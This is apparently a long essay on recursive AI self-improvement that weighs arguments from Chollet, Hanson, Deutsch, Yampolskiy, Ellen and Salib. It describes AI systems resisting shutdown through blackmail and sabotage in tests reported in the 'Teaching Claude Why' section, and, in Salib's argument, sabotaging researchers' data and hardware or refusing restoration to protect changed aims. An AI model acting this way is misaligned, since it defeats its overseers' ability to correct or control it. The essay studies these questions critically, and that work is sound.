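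Go is a favourable case because its entire environment fits inside a computer and every game ends with a clear result, which isn't true of much of science. AI research is somewhere in between, because a program can test code in seconds but a new training method may need weeks of computing. Still, Go shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture, a possibility Chollet barely allowed for in his essay.

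The argument about single brains has a different weakness. A company can run many copies of a model at once and copy what one version has learned directly into the next, while every human child has to learn from scratch. An AI system is therefore better compared to a research community, which Chollet agrees may be able to build something more intelligent than a person.

Yudkowsky also thinks a graph of world economic output shows that the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially is wrong. Chollet's own list of such systems includes personal investment, where money compounds. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has been linear, but he blames bureaucracy. The findings of Bloom and colleagues suggest a different explanation: output can grow exponentially for a long time if the number of researchers does too, but human science has had to recruit them from a limited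 population.

### Many small innovations

Chollet's civilisation-wide loop resembles the view that the economist Robin Hanson defended against Yudkowsky in 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), with "fast" meaning weeks or hours.

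Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a company whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson questions whether this plan is believable. Tools have always helped to make better tools, but he counts at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

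The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up the building of better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else. But its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

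Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a system's output becomes part of the system. For example, building a better mouse did not change Engelbart's brain.

Hanson's argument is mainly about where progress happens. If improvements come from thousands of contributors and leak from one company to the next, no single system is likely to get far ahead of the others. The economy as a whole could still speed up, as it did with farming and industry, so Hanson's claims about small innovations are compatible with expecting $r$ to be above 1.

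AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says that examples of single innovations that brought large gains could change Hanson's view. The record so far is mixed. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a simple idea with a huge effect, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 as the sum of many small improvements.

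### How the predictions have fared

Walsh's date for superhuman AI, between 2046 and 2056, already looks late. Even a sceptical essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), has a section headed "Narrow Superintelligence Is Here Today". Walsh also suggested that people might have to program much of any superhuman machine "painfully ourselves". That suggestion has not held up, since Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged (recounted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

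The distinction between doing tasks and improving at them has held up better. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. The human researchers then graded the agents' attempts. The agents could set up experiments, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses and noticing that an approach had failed. The experiment tested only that summer's models, and models were changing quickly. In a survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement. So Walsh was wrong if he meant that machines can't learn to improve their own methods, but right that success at tasks doesn't automatically bring this ability. Even Patel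 (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

Chollet wrote in 2017 that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". That is no longer true, and part of the evidence is Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to measure, at the simplest level, whether a system can adapt to something unfamiliar. In a post collected by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet explains that a system that fails the test can barely adapt at all, while one that solves it has at least some ability to adapt. Chollet also imagined people developing superhuman AI together "over centuries". The work has been collective, since large organisations build these systems out of what millions of people have written, but it has not taken centuries.

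The claim about mathematics has also held up poorly, since Salvaggio names mathematics and coding as fields where AI has gained most. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. Salvaggio cautions that the benchmarks behind such estimates favour tasks with answers a computer can check. One doubling of the pace is more than linear progress but less than an explosion. *Lossy self-improvement*, a recent restatement of Chollet's position, still predicts that the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction will weaken the self-improvement loop.

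### Measuring the loop

The newest sceptical arguments use estimates instead of analogies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) models AI progress as a chain of links. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before it. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, so modest losses compound. If three links each pass on 80% of a change, only 51% of it returns. Using a rough calculation from existing data, Wu finds that the loops are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

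Naam reaches a similar conclusion, estimating from the data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the chain-reaction arithmetic, that corresponds to a $k$ between 0.1 and 0.2, so all the later rounds together would add only 11% to 25% to an initial gain. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

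Wu's model also separates narrow abilities from broad ones, because AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most of the work that people pay for. Walsh doubted that skill at ordinary tasks would make a system good at improving itself, but a system could also become good at improving itself while its other abilities lag. Wu proposes quantities that AI companies could measure and feasibly publish to help show whether improvement is narrow or broad.

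## The view that a general mind can only gain knowledge, speed and memory

Wu and Naam estimate how strongly AI progress feeds on itself. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, raises a different doubt, about whether a general intelligence could ever turn into a higher kind of mind. He made the case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, has explained and extended it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

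1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. People are also universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood.
4. No mind can understand more than that, so there is no higher kind of mind.
5. A general intelligence can therefore improve only by gaining knowledge, speed or memory.

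### The computer and the program

In Patel's 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch defends the second step by considering whether hardware could limit a brain in ways other than speed and memory. Someone might lack the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight, or for love. But that part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. Deutsch concludes that special hardware only adds computing, so hardware limits only a brain's speed and memory. People can increase both, he says, because any technology that thinks faster than a brain could also speed up human thinking.

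Lu's theorem about self-rewriting programs supports this half of the argument.

But a laptop is also a universal computer, and it doesn't produce explanations. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons. The program must then be what sets people apart, so the argument depends mostly on its third step.

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks aliens might grasp things that people never could, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch answers this kind of suggestion in a passage from his book, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, people can never explain part of the world, and Deutsch considers that claim no better than an appeal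 to the supernatural.

That last judgement is not a proof. Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his belief that all interesting problems are soluble. He holds it because the particular claims of insolubility he has met are bad explanations. He thinks anyone who calls something impossible should be able to say why, as mathematicians can for undecidable propositions. This is a fair demand, but if nobody can meet it, we learn only that nobody has found a limit.

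The brain's universality as a computer doesn't show that it can understand everything, because computing something is different from understanding it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values grow extremely fast. With unlimited paper and time, a person could work out one of its larger values by following the rules and still not understand the answer.

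### Improvement by criticism

If Deutsch is right, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would improve as people do, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), an interview by Hall and the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch contrasts this with evolution. An engineer who thinks of making wings out of paper can reject the idea without building anything, whereas evolution has to build every intermediate design, and each one has to survive. Evolution therefore can't produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because they strike too rarely for a partial defence to help any animal survive.

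A self-improving coding agent that keeps only the edits that raise its score can get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse, even though a large redesign would make it better. An agent that understood why its code worked could plan the whole redesign.

In the conversation, Hall says that rocks erode everywhere, but in cities people use knowledge to keep repairing the ones in their buildings. Knowledge that people keep correcting can outlast any physical object. So in this view, a mind gains more from finding and correcting its mistakes than from a new design.

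Deutsch gives theoretical physics as an example of an uncorrected mistake. He thinks it has suffered from a stagnant culture since the 1920s, and he told Patel that without this stagnation people could have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s. He also blames the recent slowdown in research on faults in academic life, not on a shortage of easy discoveries. Faults in academic life don't easily explain the findings of Bloom and colleagues, which also cover industry.

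According to Siskin's summary of Deutsch's talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch also expects an AGI to be a person and thinks restricting its thinking would be slavery. A mind that can criticise any idea can criticise its own aims, so its builders could not fix those aims permanently. People who worry that an AGI's aims will drift would call such a change a failure of reliability, but for Deutsch it may be part of how a person learns.

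He also doesn't expect an explosion from copying AGIs. Two copies on the same computer each get half the memory and half the processing time, and a second computer costs money, which he assumes the AGI would have to earn. But an AI company can buy the computers. And the feedback loop behind the returns parameter $r$, in which better software lets more copies run, doesn't require a higher kind of mind.

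### Possible in principle, impossible in practice

Universality describes what a machine can compute with unlimited time and memory. Suppose two programs solve the same problem, but for an input of size $n$ one takes $2^n$ steps and the other $n^2$. At $n = 60$,

$$2^{60} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{18}, \qquad 60^2 = 3{,}600$$

At a billion steps a second, the slow program needs more than 36 years for an input of size 60, while the fast one needs less than four millionths of a second. A computer a thousand times faster hardly helps the slow program, which could then handle an input of size 70 in the same 36 years. The fast program could handle an input of size almost 1,900 in the time it previously needed for 60.

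Deutsch acknowledges this. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He distinguishes running out of time or memory from being unable to compute something at all. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) accuses him of confusing theoretical range with actual performance. The accusation is unfair to his definition, but it does apply to anyone who infers from universality that AI can't far surpass people.

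By Deutsch's account, the faster program and a better method of training neural networks both count as knowledge, since a person could learn how they work. Limiting a general mind's gains to knowledge, speed and memory therefore excludes very little of what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind. An AI may also be able to make better use of the same knowledge. A person who learns a new algorithm must either work through it slowly or run it on a computer, while an AI might build it into the way it thinks.

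Patel tested the theory on differences between people. He cited a survey in which 21–24% of American adults had the lowest level of literacy and struggled with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have come up with quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, in principle. He argues that a problem that common must come from what people have learned and what they want, not from brain damage. Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, although nothing about his brain prevents him.

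Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait that researchers haven't identified. This is a weak reply, but his main claim doesn't depend on it. Brains could differ from birth in speed and memory and still all be universal. Those differences could matter a great deal in practice, as could much larger ones between people and machines.

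### Is there such a thing as a better kind of mind?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways of surpassing people, which are the subject of *Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading group's guides:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group.
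- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, in the way that people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

Deutsch can accept speed and collective superintelligence, but he has to reject quality superintelligence unless the extra quality consists of knowledge or memory. He answers the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that there is only one threshold, becoming a universal explainer, which people have crossed and chimpanzees have not.

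Working memory provides a better argument that minds can differ in quality. People can hold only about four unfamiliar items in mind at once. They get around this by grouping, so that someone who has mastered a theorem can treat it as one item, and by writing things down. Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But writing down the parts of an idea doesn't let anyone consider them all together. If a discovery depended on how 40 things interact at once, a person could examine all 91,390 possible groups of four and still miss it.

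Deutsch's proposal to add memory to the brain meets the objection in principle, but Patel doubts that this would be easy, whereas engineers routinely add memory to computers. Until people can expand their own memory, an AI with a much larger working memory might have ideas that no unaided person would have. It would then make little practical difference whether we called this more memory or a better kind of mind.

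Bostrom's view is closer to Deutsch's than the chimpanzee comparison suggests. He argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. Humans have that reach too, if they can ever build any of the three. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a mind can do directly, and how soon. The comparison with universal computers can also support a pessimistic view of AI safety, as it does in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*.

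### The proofs of 2026

Deutsch has also long held that the existing kind of AI is not a step towards AGI. In a 2012 essay quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades. He isn't impressed by skill in unfamiliar situations, because a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest it has never seen has it too, and he attributes the wolf's skill to a sophisticated inherited program. He told Patel that if a trading program makes a fortune, the valuable idea was its inventor's. He also said that an AGI, unlike any AI, could have had the idea for the smartphone.

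In a public conversation on 24 September 2025, Sam Altman asked David Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". Sana's page *David Deutsch* summarises another interview from that year, in which he distinguished real understanding from pattern matching and described tools as enhancing human intelligence without replacing it.

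Mathematics soon provided a partial test of this view. The mathematician Daniel Litt, interviewed for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, said that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* still judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, and listed Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as only an attempt. By September, Litt was writing in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were resolving major open questions autonomously.

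On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

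Deutsch can't easily dismiss this as mere calculation. He told Hall and Ravikant that people create mathematical knowledge by conjecture, as they do all other knowledge. He also denies that creativity is just recombination, because skyscrapers were not already present in the banging together of rocks. By the same reasoning, a proof that nobody had found in 167 years was not already present in Claude's training data.

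He could instead compare the AI to evolution, which by his account creates new knowledge without explaining anything. Some AI mathematics fits that description. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, generates programs, varies them and keeps the better ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made small improvements to the best known results on 23 of 67 problems. The Riemann proof fits less well. A proof checker can confirm each intermediate result, but it can't show which ones will lead to the goal. Alpöge or Claude had to guess, and Claude made at least one of the important guesses.

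The proof still falls short of the test that Deutsch accepted, partly because Alpöge chose the problem, which had attracted him since his student days. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) had made a similar point about OpenAI's results that autumn, for which people supplied both the problems and the history of work on them. The proof also lacks an explanation. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026). For now, people know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. That is a serious gap if mathematics exists to produce understanding and not just theorems, as the mathematician Bill Thurston held in a line quoted in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026).

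Choosing the problem seems less important. Doctoral students often work on problems their supervisors picked, and people still credit them with creating knowledge. The 2026 proofs are strong evidence that AI can contribute new and difficult ideas, at least in mathematics, but the evidence that it can explain them is much weaker.

The Riemann proof is a challenge for people too, since Alpöge's draft would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Deutsch's theory implies that people can eventually understand why the hypothesis is true, perhaps through a much shorter proof, but it puts no limit on how long that could take.

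### What this leaves for self-improvement

Deutsch's view rules out fundamental self-improvement only in the sense that no redesign could let a general intelligence understand something that people could never understand, however much time and memory they had. An AI could still rewrite its own improver and become so much faster and better informed that people could not keep up. That is enough for the equations for an accelerating takeoff to apply. They would apply equally to human researchers if each discovery let a laboratory double its staff overnight.

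An AI that is not yet a universal explainer has more to gain, because becoming one would extend its reach even by Deutsch's standard. He thinks this is possible, though he expects it to take a new understanding of creativity and not just larger versions of existing systems. But an AI can speed up AI research without being a universal explainer if it is good at enough of the work.

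## The view that self-modification cannot stay reliable

Some writers think self-improvement is limited less by how far it could go than by how long a system can keep changing itself before something goes wrong. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy worries about faults that pass unnoticed from one version to the next. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser with the protest group Stop AI, draws on Forrest Landry's work to argue that no machine can keep track of everything it does to the world. Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks a capable AI would see the danger and decline to build a successor.

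### Faults that no test catches

A system can find and remove bugs that lower its scores, but bugs that do no harm yet don't show up there. Yampolskiy argued in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) that these harmless bugs could build up over the generations, as mutations do in living things, until the system malfunctions, breaks down or misjudges its own successors.

A fault in the judge, which decides whether a change is an improvement, could do the most damage. Suppose a scoring program gives the wrong score to any answer longer than 10,000 words. Nobody notices while the answers are short, but when a later version writes longer ones, the system starts using wrong scores to choose its successors.

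The comparison with mutations also gives some reason for optimism. Bacteria have copied themselves imperfectly for billions of years without dying out, because natural selection removes mutations once they start to do serious harm. But selection needs a large population, many of whose members die. A single program that overwrites itself has neither a population nor an earlier version to fall back on. If it kept its old versions, it could return to one from before a fault, provided the fault was detected.

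Noticing a bad change may get harder as the system improves. Yampolskiy points out that most changes are trade-offs, and asks how anyone should rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. A system that wants more general intelligence would also have to measure intelligence above its own level, which he calls an unsolved problem. And the system has no higher-level part to judge changes to its top-level parts, a difficulty he credits Hugo de Garis with raising.

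In some fields a weak judge can assess a strong performer. A beginner can see who won a game of Go, and a proof checker can confirm a proof it could never have found. But there is no comparable test of whether a system has good judgement in unfamiliar situations, or the right aims.

Yampolskiy also argues that a system can't fully model itself. A complete model would fill the system's memory and leave no room to record the result. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory becomes part of the system and needs modelling too. A system that can understand itself at first might also lose that ability as it grows more complex. This rules out a perfect self-simulation, but useful changes rarely need one. For example, Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent improved its own code without one.

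His short "proof" that intentional self-improvement is impossible is weaker. He reasons that if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, the rewriting is part of the solution, so the original program could already solve the problem. Like Lu's theorem, this argument concerns only what a program can eventually do, so it does not rule out gains in speed, such as those a person gets by building a calculator to multiply.

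### Keeping the aims while changing everything else

If a system replaces most of its code, what keeps its aims in place? In a longer paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy asks whether some parts, such as the encoded goals and the module that checks new versions, would have to stay fixed, like stretches of DNA that related species share almost unchanged. He suspects that a system growing more rational would treat the constraints its builders gave it as biases and remove them. A proof that the code is safe would not prevent this for long, because it covers only the code as it stood, and each rewrite needs a new proof. Yampolskiy does expect that re-proving slightly altered code would be easier than starting again. (There is also a logical obstacle to a system's proving that its own reasoning is sound.)

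A neural network's goals, so far as it has any, depend on the same weights as its skills, so training that improves the skills can also change the goals. Freezing the goals is easiest to picture in a program that stores them in a separate file.

Yampolskiy's convergence theory predicts that all self-improving systems seeking superintelligence will end up with much the same design, wherever they start. The design would be a practical version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes perfectly rational decisions but needs unlimited computing power. He assumes that intelligence has an upper limit. Different systems would reach that limit by different routes, then shrink their code to run faster, until each found the smallest program with that level of ability. He also expects their goals to converge, since almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and protect itself.

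If the theory were right, a system's initial design would hardly matter in the end. But Yampolskiy presents it as an intuition, and says it fails if intelligence has no limit, if several equally small programs share the top level of ability, or if systems specialise in different environments. It is also doubtful that seeking speed would lead a system to smaller code. A program that tries every possible answer can be very short and extremely slow, so a system trying to run faster might well choose longer code.

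Two systems with the same design could still have different aims. AIXI pursues whatever reward its environment supplies, and two systems that both gather resources may use them for opposite purposes.

### A world more complex than the machine

Most of Yampolskiy's obstacles concern a system working on its own code. He also reports a result by Matt Mahoney about how much information a closed system can gain. The first version and the number $n$ are enough to specify version $n$ of a program that rewrites itself without outside input. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ binary digits, so after a million rounds the program can contain only about 20 bits more information than it started with. It may still be much faster, because a few bits can be enough to specify a far better method. To gain more information than this, a system has to learn from the world, which is where Ellen's argument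 starts.

Ellen set it out in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a commentary on a press release about a planned sit-in at the company's gates. The release put the chance that AGI will cause human extinction above 99%. Ellen's reasons, in order, are roughly these:

1. An AGI that maintains itself keeps acting on the world, and keeps changing as it learns.
2. To stay safe, it has to detect, model, evaluate and correct the effects of its own parts as they spread.
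3. The world is more complex than any control system inside the machine, so some harmful effects escape correction.
4. Over a long enough time, these failures build up until they are lethal.
5. Meanwhile, parts of the machine that happen to create good conditions for their own survival become more common. Machines can tolerate temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, so the world gradually becomes uninhabitable for us.

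In the comments, a critic objected to the third step, writing that "You don't have to simulate something to reason about it." Ellen answered that a system can't predict a failure it can't simulate, and so can't act to prevent it.

The critic is right about the general principle. A program that counts down from any whole number will stop at zero, and a person can know this without running it for every number. Engineers also prevent failures they haven't predicted. For example, a pressure valve on a boiler opens no matter what caused the pressure to rise.

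Whether similar shortcuts exist for an AGI depends on how its safe and dangerous actions are distributed. If a single threshold separates them, as with pressure in a boiler, a simple controller is enough. But if they are mixed together like the outputs of a hash function, where changing one character of the input changes the whole result, a simpler controller may be unable to tell them apart. Ellen says Landry was working with the researcher Anders Sandberg to turn this "hashiness" into a mathematical model. Even a finished model would not establish how scrambled the effects of a real AGI are, and a cautious system could choose actions whose effects are easy to predict.

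The critic's other main suggestion was to divide power. An agent with a small chance of going wrong in any year could split into several independent agents, each controlling a share of the resources, so that the rest could overpower any one that failed. Ellen replied that a network of machines has no stable boundaries between agents, and that if one part hijacks another, their failures are no longer independent. This is a serious problem for copies of a single model, which share its blind spots, but it doesn't show that independence is impossible. The critic eventually gave up on the discussion.

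Another objection in the thread was that semiconductor factories have failures all the time, yet these don't accumulate until everybody at the factory is dead, because people and machines notice and correct errors. Ellen's answer, one of the better parts of the argument, is that factories depend on a human economy, so a factory that poisoned too many people would lose its workers and suppliers. An AGI that could do every job needed to maintain itself would not face that pressure, and only its internal controls would protect people.

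However, this answer shifts the argument from reliability to safety. We would consider the machines in Ellen's fifth step unsafe, but they are reliable by their own standards, because they repair and reproduce themselves successfully for a very long time. So even if Ellen is right, it doesn't follow that accumulated errors would stop self-improvement.

Ordinary error-correcting codes don't solve the problem either. In *The control problem*, Ellen recalls a physicist who thought "super good error correction code" would be enough. Such a code can restore a damaged file because it adds extra data calculated from the original. But nobody has an original record of the correct effects on the world to compare against. People would have to decide which effects count as errors, and then find ways to detect them.

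Ellen makes a reasonable case that permanent safety is hard to guarantee, but not that failure is more than 99% likely. That figure requires failures to keep occurring faster than they can be corrected, indefinitely, and the thread contains no measurement of either rate. A commenter also noted that evolutionary pressures can change if people arrange for safe systems to spread more easily than dangerous ones. Ellen told critics that he had never claimed a mathematical proof, and that he and Landry had replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning".

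### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turns the worry about reliability into a prediction about behaviour. The usual argument says that people should fear a more capable AI because its aims may differ from theirs, and almost any aim gives it reason to seek power and resist shutdown. Salib points out that an AI thinking of building a more capable successor is in the same position. (The "fear" is metaphorical. The AI only has to act as if it were afraid.)

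An AI that copies its goal into its successor may still end up in conflict with it. Salib imagines an AI whose training rewards it for making paper clips. If it gives its successor a goal of the same form, the successor earns credit only for its own paper clips and becomes a competitor for metal. Having the two share a single reward may not solve this, because a system doesn't necessarily learn to want what its training rewards. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal. If the successor learns to value casting it, which produces more clips, it does well on the shared reward but doesn't do what the first AI values.

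This kind of mismatch happens in real systems. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it had no use for.

What an AI does then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor (making sure it has the intended aims).

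| Order in which the abilities arrive | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it recognises the risk, then pauses |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause |
| Recognise, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor |
| Recognise, align, improve | Improves once it is able to, already knowing how to do it safely |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it is able to |

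So fear holds an AI back only if it becomes able to solve alignment after it can already understand the risk and build a better AI. Salib thinks this order is likely, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the risk, including the risk to an AI from its successor, when it was still poor at machine learning research. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over whether they are improved. In an interview with Lawfare, he said the danger from recursive self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" than the standard story suggests.

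### Replies to Salib

Competition is the most immediate problem. People also understand the risk, but they keep building more capable AI because they expect their rivals to. Salib replies that AIs might coordinate better, since there would be few at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. The AIs would still have to deal with people, who would keep making new models and retiring old ones. Salib suggests that AIs might stop this by corrupting researchers' data, planting bugs and damaging hardware. This offers little reassurance, because an AI that did so would already be badly out of control.

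Even if nineteen systems out of twenty hold back, the twentieth can still improve itself. It may not care whether its successor shares its aims, or it may simply aim to do what its users ask. Current models are closer to the second case. They write much of the code that goes into their successors because people tell them to, and progress at Anthropic has sped up. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, which is about AIs that pursue their own goals, but it means that AI can contribute to recursive improvement without deciding to improve itself.

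An AI could also choose changes that leave its aims alone, such as running on faster chips, using better tools, or making temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but he calls it a limited improvement and warns that a large enough increase in speed could change what a system cares about. Copies may compete with each other if each copy's goal refers to that copy. Yet Robeyns and colleagues' agent roughly tripled its score without any change to its weights, so an AI may be able to improve considerably before it has to risk retraining.

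A self-modifying AI could keep backups of its earlier versions, which seems an easy precaution. Salib, posting as petersalib on the Alignment Forum, argued that an AI whose aims had changed would not want to restore a backup, because it would want to protect its new aims. This is a good objection to letting the new version decide. The old version or a person could control the decision instead, although this gets harder as the gap in ability between them and the new version grows.

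Finally, AI may get better at alignment. Salib argues that this would be good news for people as well, because if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would be close to solving it themselves. But alignment could be easier between two AIs than between a person and an AI. An AI can start its successor from a copy of its own weights, which preserves its aims without anyone having to understand them, whereas people can't copy their values into a machine.

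Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that develop training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in models. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals", but it didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which matters most for a system that keeps changing.

### Passing aims to a model today

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether developers can give a model the aims they intend. In fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers tried several ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it still misbehaved in such tests.

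Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its actions, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much training data brought it to about 1%.

A much smaller set of training examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked equally well although it looked nothing like the tests. The model trained on it also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, though the tasks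 used were meant to make the model safer.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests was a less reliable way to improve behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without it. A self-improving system that checked its successors with a fixed set of tests could likewise approve one that had learned only to pass them.

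Even the better methods have limits. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and their tests cover only some of the ways a model could go wrong. They also write that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved, and that it remains to be seen whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, said in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

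The experiments suggest a way around part of Salib's problem. Claude wrote the advice examples, then revised them to fit the constitution. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. An imperfect model therefore helped to train a better-behaved one, because the standard for both the examples and the revisions was a text outside the model. If every generation learns from the same text, it doesn't have to inherit its aims from the previous generation, and drift is less likely to compound. But a model still has to interpret the text, and Kutasov and colleagues did not run the process over a long series of models, each training the next.

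## Does an improved system become a better improver?

A coding agent that has rewritten itself ten times may solve more tasks without being any better at rewriting itself. An accelerating takeoff requires the agent to get better at both, because part of each gain has to make it better at finding the next one.

### Two improvers, one starting point

Rising scores can't show whether an improved system is a better improver, because the improver and the system it works on usually change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) give an example in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Suppose any improver would raise system A's score by 0.1 and system B's by 0.8, because B is easier to fix. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good. A much better improver may also produce smaller gains than the one before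 it, if the system already does well on the test and has little left to gain.

To separate the two effects, let $g(S, I)$ be the gain that improver $I$ produces from system $S$ on a fixed budget, measured on held-out tasks (tasks kept out of the improvement process). Two rounds of ordinary self-improvement reveal only two of the four combinations:

| | Old improver, $I_0$ | New improver, $I_1$ |
|---|---|---|
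| Original system, $S_0$ | Known from round 1 | Unknown |
| Improved system, $S_1$ | Unknown | Known from round 2 |

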